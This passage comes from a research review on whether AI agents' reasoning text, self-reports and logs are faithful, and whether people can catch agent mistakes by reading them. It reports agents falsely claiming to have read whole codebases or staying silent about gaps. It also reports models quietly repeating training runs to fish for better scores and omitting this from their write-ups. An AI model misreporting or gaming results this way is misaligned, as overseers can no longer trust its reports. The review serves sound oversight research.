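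In about four out of five incomplete reviews, the agent either did not mention the gap or falsely claimed to have read everything. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew that someone had to look again.

Grok-4.6 kept silent in 54 of its 82 incomplete reviews and made a false claim in eight. Claude Opus 5 never kept silent but made false claims in 36 of its 61. Counting only false claims would make Grok-4.6 look far more honest than counting silence as well.

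A language model classified these reports too, but it had a narrower task than Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's judge because software had already identified from the transcript which files the agent saw. Smyth and colleagues built demanding reviews because simpler ones did not reliably produce the problem, so it is probably less common in routine work than in their tests. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), which used human annotators, found false claims of success in 22.8% of responses after a tool had failed. An instruction to be transparent reduced this to 9.3%.

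A report can also mislead when every statement in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a method for training language models. The benchmark was a recent method that human researchers had developed and neither model had seen.

Both models struggled, then repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some results, and Sol did not mention them. Both described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or came from existing work. By a generous estimate, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but the figure was 15% when Epoch AI excluded the gains from repeats and allowed for Sol's slower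 training.

Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so someone who checked each sentence against the execution log might find nothing wrong. The write-ups left out how many attempts the agent made to get its best score, which the reader needed to know. This example comes from a single research task, but the same problem can arise whenever an agent chooses which of its results to report.

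The models' reasoning text was more revealing. Fable 5 wrote there that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It played this down in its self-report.

### Testing whether stated reasons are the real ones

Reasoning text can be unfaithful by including a reason that made no difference, which a test like emptying Green's pot can reveal. It can also be unfaithful by leaving out a reason that did make a difference. To test for such omissions, researchers add an influence and check whether it appears in the reasoning text.

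They often do this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question normally and chooses, for example, B.
2. The researchers ask again, but add a hint in favour of C, such as a remark that the user thinks C is correct.
3. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness score is the share of answer-changing hints that the model acknowledges. If hints change 40 answers and the model acknowledges the hint in ten of those cases, the score is 25%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found scores of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

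Young applied the same kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. Scores ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its score better than its size did. Scores also varied with the type of hint, and the score across the models was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

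In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer, but some of the difference may be ordinary summarising, since final answers are shorter. Either way, a person who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

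These percentages depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models or studies are therefore hard to interpret, though the 50-point gap between the highest and lowest models is much larger than the difference between classification methods.

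A model's explanations can also mention some influences and omit others. In Cornish and Rogers's experiment with logic puzzles, which Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models used the hints more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is a concern for agents that learn from rewards, because training can change their behaviour without changing their explanations to match.

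A high score on the hint test is limited evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation that mentions the planted hint may still omit other influences on the answer. The test also covers single answers to exam questions, whereas an agent may make hundreds of connected decisions.

*RFEval* (2026) changes the model's reasoning instead of the question, inserting text that argues for a different conclusion. The inserted text must affect the model's later reasoning or its answer. The output must also be consistent, which means the model must give an explicit reason for any change of position. Suppose researchers insert "the pot still needs an onion" into Green's reasoning. If Green accepts this but fetches a plate without explaining why, its reasoning fails the consistency condition.

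Researchers can also test whether the text helps predict a model's behavior. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a simulator receives a model's reasoning about one question and predicts the model's answer to a slightly different one. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) instead estimates which parts of the input drove the decision and which drove the explanation, then compares them. The match was largely unrelated to how accurately the model performed its task, and training could improve the match without making performance worse.

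### Beliefs and moves in strategic games

Games make it possible to check whether a move follows from a stated belief, because researchers can calculate the best move. Suppose a model believes that its opponent will play A 30% of the time and B 70% of the time. The model earns these points:

| Model's move | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2 |
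| B | 3 | 5 | 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.4 |

The model should play B. If it plays A, its belief could be accurate and sincerely stated and still fail to explain the move.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B for such gaps. The models played a version of poker, repeated games like the one above, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who does not know a secret word. The researchers asked the models to estimate hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or card, and trained probes (simple statistical models) to predict the same facts from the numbers inside the network.

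In four of five comparisons, the probes' estimates were more accurate than the models' stated estimates. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to build the probe differently. The models therefore often contained better information than their answers did.

The models also made poor use of the information. In about 95% of the repeated games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. That count includes small gains, so the size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama's play got only 34.4% of the way from random choice to optimal play. The models underused their stated estimates too.

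One cause was the models' preference for the letter A. When A was the best move, they often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they were much less decisive when the best move was B. After the researchers rearranged the labels, the models still favored the letter A, regardless of its position in the list. An explanation based only on the opponent's habits would omit this preference.

A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Sobotka and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to represent a different belief about the opponent. In the repeated games, this moved the model's choices in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the moves more, but the models did not consistently earn more.

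In the repeated games, the models were told to answer with only a single letter, so these results do not show how well a move follows from reasoning that a model writes first. The gap may also be smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it mostly disappeared in games with two possible moves but reappeared in games with three.

Some researchers treat stated reasons as direct evidence of strategy. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had models including GPT-5 choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and recorded a private reason for each choice. In the basic two-player game, 65% of matches ended in an attack. When the game had a known length of ten periods, every match ended in an attack, and the models' stated reason was that cooperation would unravel backwards from the last period. When the models could exchange messages, the share of matches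 ending in an attack fell from 65% to 42.5%, and the stated reasons shifted to trust and reciprocity.

Faithful reasons would change with the actions in this way. But the models may instead be reproducing the textbook argument for each version of the game, regardless of what produced the choice. The instructions asked for the action, then a message, then the reasoning, so the models may have chosen a move before generating the reason for it. Changing or removing a stated consideration in individual matches would be a stronger test of whether the reasons are faithful.

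### Explanations written by a second system

An agent with a black-box policy produces actions without any reasons, so another system has to write the explanation. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, do this in three steps:

1. Software observes the agent in many situations and builds a decision tree that imitates it. The tree is a series of questions about the situation, ending in an action. Because the tree's mistakes can lead to situations that the agent seldom reaches, the software adds examples from those situations as well.
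2. For the decision that needs explaining, the software follows the tree from the first question to the action and records the path.
3. A language model receives this path, a description of the environment and some examples, and writes an explanation.

In the simulated rescue used to test the method, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. An engineer who explores every room first and one who clears rubble immediately may both move east, but their decision paths differ. The explorer's path contains questions about unexplored rooms, while the other engineer's path also contains questions about rubble.

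In these ambiguous cases, GPT-4 tended to assume the agent was trying to rescue people as soon as possible. When the agent was exploring first, GPT-4 never identified the strategy from a plain record of the agent's behaviour. With the decision path, it identified the strategy in 90% of cases, but the agent's specific goal in only 35%. The researchers could check these answers because they had written the agents' strategies.

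The explanations also helped people predict what the agent would do. In a study with 29 participants, the odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with a path-based explanation as with none. Participants always predicted first without an explanation and then with one, so seeing the problem a second time may account for part of the gain. It would not explain why people also predicted better with path-based explanations than with explanations written from a plain record of behaviour. Participants did not reliably notice invented details, which is a problem for anyone who checks an agent by reading about it.

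Such an explanation can predict the agent's actions correctly, but that doesn't establish how the original network made its decision. Suppose that, in every situation the software observed, rubble appeared only in unexplored rooms. The tree might check for rubble while the network responded to unexplored rooms, and the two would behave identically until the agent entered an explored room with rubble in it. Researchers can look for such cases by changing the situation, but they also need to check how often the tree chooses the same action as the agent and whether the language model added anything to the path. Zhang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that no post-hoc method guarantees an account of the actual decision process, but they argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough for its purpose. That is reasonable for anticipating the agent's next move but less so for finding the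 cause of an accident.

*Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains the explanation-writing model itself, and reports that the model's explanations help both people and language models predict an agent's decisions. Admoni extends the idea from single decisions to summaries of an agent's whole strategy. Users strongly preferred these summaries to selected demonstrations of the agent's behaviour, but she warns that faithfulness becomes harder to assess as explanations become more abstract and fluent.

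The policy tree that Zhang, Liang and colleagues built for *Overcooked* avoids the problem of imitation because it plays the game itself, and the path followed through the tree is the rule that determined the action.

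## Does showing an AI's reasoning help people judge its answers?

An explanation can accurately describe what an AI did and still be no use to the reader. In most controlled experiments on whether explanations help people judge answers, a person sees a question, a single AI answer and sometimes an explanation, then decides whether to accept the answer.

### Better judgement or more agreement?

Researchers disagree about whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad or merely persuade them to agree. Seeing an explanation should make people accept fewer wrong answers if it improves their judgement, and more if it only persuades them.

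Many early experiments could not show whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps people judge its answers, because the AI was much more accurate than the participants and any extra agreement with it raised their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, cite an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. If people copied the AI's answer for half the reviews, chosen at random, and used their own for the rest, they would be right about 69% of the time. If an explanation persuaded them to copy 80% of the answers instead, they would be right about 80% of the time, even though they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

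Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to classify beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, which is the probability it assigned to that answer. Others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words or phrases in a review or an argument of up to two sentences that a person had written for a logic question.

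On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time. No type of explanation was significantly better than showing just the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, as the persuasion account predicts. But on book reviews, people did 5% better with an explanation when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot.

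Of these tasks, the logic questions come closest to showing people an AI's reasoning. Each explanation supported the AI's answer even when it was wrong, so participants sometimes read a competent argument for a false conclusion, of the kind language models can also write.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. For example, if an AI says only that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws its route, the person can follow the line and check that it doesn't cross a wall. Highlighting the words in a review that influenced the AI doesn't make checking easier in this way, because the person still has to read the review and judge it.

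If the route an AI draws through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the maze may still have a solution. A valid route to the exit proves that the maze has a solution, even if the AI found its answer in some other way. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness, or whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer, largely irrelevant to judging an individual answer, though it may matter to someone debugging the AI.

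Fok and Weld list 29 results from experiments on AI advice. In the five where they judge that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, people had done so with only the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld classified experiments whose results were already known, so the pattern supports their argument but does not test it independently.

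*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tests this question directly. It proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting the answer right. For example, suppose an AI gets one maze in five wrong and each wrong answer costs a person 50 cents. Accepting every answer costs 10 cents per maze on average, so checking is worthwhile only if the person values the effort at less than 10 cents.

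In a small maze, checking the AI's answer might take 3 cents' worth of effort, so the person checks with or without an explanation. In a large maze, it might take 40 cents' worth, so the person accepts the answer without checking. If a drawn route cuts the effort to 5 cents' worth, the person checks. If written directions cut it only to 30 cents' worth, the person still accepts the answer without checking. An explanation therefore has to make checking easier than doing the task, and easy enough to be worthwhile given the stakes.

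Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 participants in total. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The table shows how four changes affected overreliance, measured as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Some participants appear in more than one comparison.

| Change | Participants compared | Effect on overreliance |
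|---|---|---|
| Adding a drawn route | 340 | Lower in 50 × 50 mazes, no clear change in 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 mazes |
| Giving written directions instead of a drawn route | 340 | Higher in 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 mazes |
| Changing the route's colour after it crosses a wall | 15 people saw this version | Fell to 0% |
| Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze | 114 | Lower |

In the fifth study, 76 people valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow. These results show that overreliance is not inevitable. The researchers had expected the drawn route to help in medium-sized mazes too, but it did not.

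Overreliance was no lower with written directions than with no explanation, which is a warning for anyone who designs decision logs. The directions contained the same route as the drawing, but people had to trace "left, up, right" through the maze themselves. The experiment also favoured explanations, because the AI's route visibly crossed a wall whenever it was wrong. Reasoning text may contain no such obvious sign of an error.

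### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

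People and AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people managed 55% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

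The type of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). They did better on average when people created something, such as text or an image (g = 0.19), but the confidence interval included zero. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. This result averages over many kinds of explanation, so it does not rule out a benefit from the few that make checking easy.

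Most of those experiments predate the wide use of language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments with generative AI, collecting 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The pattern was similar. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 effect sizes that allowed the comparison, they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

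In the newer experiments, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. Explanations may have improved, or people may defer more to an AI that is better than they are. Vaccaro and colleagues report this result only for the comparison with people working alone, which cannot distinguish between these possibilities. They also call the analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without.

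### What people notice in reasoning text

To test whether reasoning text improves judgement, an experiment needs a group that sees only the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports such a comparison, with 25 people per group and an incentive to judge the AI's answers correctly. People accepted 57.3% of answers when they saw only the solution, 58.5% with a summary of the reasoning and 64.5% with the full reasoning text. Of the answers they accepted, 47.3%, 43.6% and 41.9% respectively were wrong. These figures imply that people wrongly accepted about 27%, 26% and 27% of all answers, and rightly accepted about 30%, 33% and 37%.

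| What people saw | Right answers accepted, % of all answers | Wrong answers accepted, % of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 30.2 | 27.1 |
| Solution and reasoning summary | 33.0 | 25.5 |
| Solution and full reasoning text | 37.5 | 27.0 |

Almost all of the increase in acceptance with full reasoning text came from right answers, which looks more like a small improvement in judgement than persuasion, as the paper describes it. The groups were so small that this improvement could easily be chance, and the reasoning text did not reduce the number of wrong answers people accepted.

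*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which flaws people notice in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one image with a description of a moral situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

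| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice and also the most common flaw in reasoning that six models wrote for similar scenarios. Some participants may have considered the missing step too obvious to state. Participants who did not notice a flaw reported almost as much agreement and trust as those who read intact reasoning. People who noticed a flaw may have differed in other ways from people who did not, so the ratings do not prove that noticing it lowered trust.

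Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps") and in 40.5% when it was confident ("definitely", "clearly"), but agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages seem to include cases where the reasoning had no flaws, because they are well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flaw. So part of the drop with confident wording may reflect fewer false alarms, although tone had the largest effect when steps were missing. Every participant saw some reasoning, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have judged the verdicts better without it.

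### Does a clearer layout help?

People might find flaws in an AI's reasoning more easily if the text is better organised. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for presenting reasoning, with 50 participants. GPT-5 generated the text for problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering. The researchers planted a single error in some versions and asked participants to find the faulty step, if there was one.

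| Format | Chose it as overall favourite | Found the planted error | Reported an error in correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Subproblems solved in order | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

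The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. Plain reasoning was best on both measures of accuracy. The gap in finding errors is large, but the false-alarm rates are based on few judgements because each participant assessed each format only once in this task. For example, rates of 7.7% and 20.8% could come from 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24 judgements.

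Participants also saw all six versions of the same problem, so they could have found an error by comparing a faulty version with a correct one. A person checking a real answer would rarely have a correct version to compare it with. The low score for direct answers is hard to interpret because those answers contain little reasoning to search for a mistake.

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar gap between ratings and performance. He had Llama 3.3 70B divide its reasoning into self-contained steps, each with a goal, premises and a result. Readers could click on a step to highlight the earlier steps it depended on. In an experiment, 37 people used this format and 43 read ordinary reasoning text. Everyone checked the model's answers to four arithmetic word problems, two of which were wrong.

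People rated the structured version more useful than ordinary reasoning text (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and easier to use (6.09 against 5.69). However, they judged 62% of the answers correctly with the structured version, compared with 68% for ordinary reasoning text. Accepting every answer would have scored 50%. The difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant. A rough 95% interval for the structured version's effect on accuracy, calculated from the published figures, runs from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 5, so a large benefit is unlikely.

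Schröppel also measured whether people's feedback led the model to a correct answer, which was possible only if they had recognised a mistake. Of the 37 people with the structured version, 13 recognised at least one mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary text. With groups this small, that difference could also be chance. Length is a likely problem, because repeating the context in every step made the model's output about three times as long, which may have cancelled any effort saved by the clearer layout.

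### Telling people when the AI is likely to be wrong

A short warning takes much less effort to read than an argument. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year, using details such as age, education and working hours. The AI's predictions were right in 80% of cases. The researchers trained a second model to group cases by how often the AI was wrong about them, so they could tell participants how accurate the AI was for similar individuals.

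| Information from the AI | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |

Only the two groups with information specific to each case did significantly better than people without the AI. Their averages were slightly above the AI's own 80%. Identifying the AI's strengths and weaknesses required an extra model but was no better than showing its confidence.

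The benefit depended on the warnings being right. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that half of the AI's mistakes came with a low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. People who saw either kind of figure were less likely than those who saw only the prediction to follow the AI when the figure was low, but more likely to accept its mistakes when the figure was high.

### Which findings apply to agents?

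The effort of checking should matter for agents too, but it is hard to predict whether logs will reduce it. Repeating an agent's work could take a developer days, so a log that takes 20 minutes to check might save a lot of effort, like the drawn route in a large maze. But agents' logs are much longer than the explanations in these experiments. Lim and colleagues' problems took about four steps on average, while the median coding session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied had 59 actions.

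People will probably have more trouble with missing steps when they work with agents. Park and colleagues' participants could compare the reasoning with the image and description, but a developer who reads only an agent's self-report has nothing to compare it with, and those reports leave out about nine actions in ten. User ratings will probably also remain a poor measure of whether a format helps people find mistakes.

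The accuracy figures may not carry over to agents. A single answer is right or wrong, but an agent can make a mistake and correct it later, or make a choice that looks harmless until much later in the task. Finding a false statement is therefore different from finding the decision that caused the failure, so experiments on multi-step logs have to measure both. Agents also leave an execution log, so a developer can check some claims without following the agent's reasoning.

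Most participants in these experiments were also online workers with little at stake, while a developer may know the project well and have to live with the result. Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments with payments suggest that higher stakes make people check more carefully. Knowledge of the task may matter even more, since the 2024 meta-analysis found that people improved on the AI's performance mainly where they were already better than the AI. A reviewer who could not have done the agent's work may struggle to judge it from any log.

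## Can people find an agent's mistakes by reading its log?

In the few experiments that have measured this, people who reviewed an agent's finished work missed roughly half of its mistakes. These experiments compared one kind of log with another, or tested how people check an agent's code. None included a group that worked without a log, so they don't measure how much the log helps.

The most direct evidence comes from three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, writes code and handles files. Its log contains a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had only 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

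### Supervising a web agent

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or ask the agent to try again. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

| Task | Attempts that ended wrong |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
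| Compare annual passes with daily tickets for the Seattle Aquarium | 10 of 12 |

In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the cart contained three items. The participant read and believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

The aquarium task involved a family of two adults and two children planning four visits in a year. For six participants, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of them noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and these participants disagreed about whether to use the average, highest or weekend price.

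The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not count such default assumptions as errors unless the participant had specified something else, so a stricter count would have found more failures.

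Most of the wrong recipe lists had a different cause. The agent did not scroll down to the site's appetiser section, although its heading was visible. To catch this, a reader had to notice something the agent had not done.

Some participants noticed a warning sign but continued. During the aquarium task, one noticed that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it. The failure counts therefore depend on the agent's ability and people's willingness to check, as well as the quality of the log.

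### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

Participants had complained that the log was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter summaries in a second study. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The citation version was a short justification of the answer with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying a museum membership would not bring guests.

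Participants returned to a finished task, read one of the summaries and judged whether the answer was correct. They could also say they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as a correct response for some tasks. They could always read the full log.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
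| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so neighbouring rows differ by only three. A bigger problem is that each summary came with its own three tasks, so the wrong answers shown with the specification may have been easier to spot.

Extra effort may also explain part of the difference. People spent about two minutes longer with the specification and turned to the original log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some found the specification hard to follow because it separated the facts from the order of events. On average, participants ranked the full log last for overall preference but first for checking an answer.

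### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that combined the full log with a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong. This time they balanced the tasks between the two interfaces. Participants could use the browser freely and had about five minutes per answer.

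| Measure | Ordinary log | New interface | Effect size (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | Includes zero |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

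People seem to have found errors faster with the new interface but, judging by the published averages, they did not find more of them. They rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, of which people wrongly rejected two with the ordinary log and none with the new interface.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, people were more confident on average when they accepted a right answer (5.05) than when they accepted a wrong one (3.64). With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 for right answers and 4.82 for wrong ones, so people's confidence no longer helped to tell them apart. However, people accepted only 11 wrong answers with each interface, and the interval for the effect barely excludes zero.

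The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed, because readers could have mistaken them for an independent check. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as complete still got a tick.

The test may also have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which could have made their accuracy similar with either interface. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life, so people may miss more errors outside the lab.

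### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

In the second study, the most prominent reason people gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process looked reasonable. One person wrote that the steps seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct". Another person thought they could have followed a similar process themselves.

A flaw in the agent's process is a good reason to doubt its answer. One participant caught an error because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. But a sensible plan doesn't show that every step worked. In the aquarium task, the agent could plan to find the ticket prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the passes, and its answer can still be wrong if one of the prices is a guess. A flowchart makes this plan easy to approve but leaves out the detail that would reveal the guess.

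Supporting evidence could mislead people in the same way. Some accepted a wrong answer because they could see screenshots for each criterion. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. They had particular trouble judging whether the agent had searched thoroughly, because the log showed only the sources the agent had used.

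A larger experiment found a similar pattern with code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions said that these tests covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows where their checking failed.

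| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without such a targeted check, for example by inspecting the code.

The largest drop was between checking something and checking something relevant. In one task, the program had to subtract refunds from a member's balance, but the agent's code ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code might not reveal this mistake. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. To choose that test, a person has to think about how the code might fail, and reading a record of what the agent did may not prompt them to do so.

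Participants in this experiment worked from the code, the test results and the agent's messages, so it did not test logs. It suggests that passing tests can reassure people in the same way as a reasonable plan. The overall detection rate depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest.

### How developers check agents at work

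People who use agents every day might develop better habits. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they use agents. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked at the researchers' company.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They gave it small tasks, often agreed on a plan with it first, and reviewed the finished code. When they did look at its reasoning or list of actions, they mostly skimmed. If they spotted a problem midway, some found it easier to stop the agent and start again than to redirect it.

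They also relied on four shortcuts when reviewing. For example, many treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One developer read the plan and the result but did not care what happened in between. Relying on the plan is risky because agents abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps in the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied.

Developers often took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, but relying on tests would have missed every silent defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Developers also spot-checked code, stated reasons and summaries. One developer compared the agent's actions with its explanations and concluded that it "did the right thing based on what it said". That comparison can reveal an inconsistency, but it doesn't establish whether the stated approach was right, and a summary leaves out most of the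 actions.

The remaining shortcut was to trust the agent with unfamiliar work, which developers were least able to judge. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit".

These habits are partly a sensible response to the stakes and to the time that review takes. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that people check more when more is at stake. Reviewing an agent's code is also slow, because developers understand it less well than code they wrote themselves and may have to review it all again after each correction.

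The interviews cover how developers say they work, but don't measure how many mistakes they miss. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that live monitoring was rare because the tasks were small. An agent that works for hours could do much more damage before anyone reviews the result.

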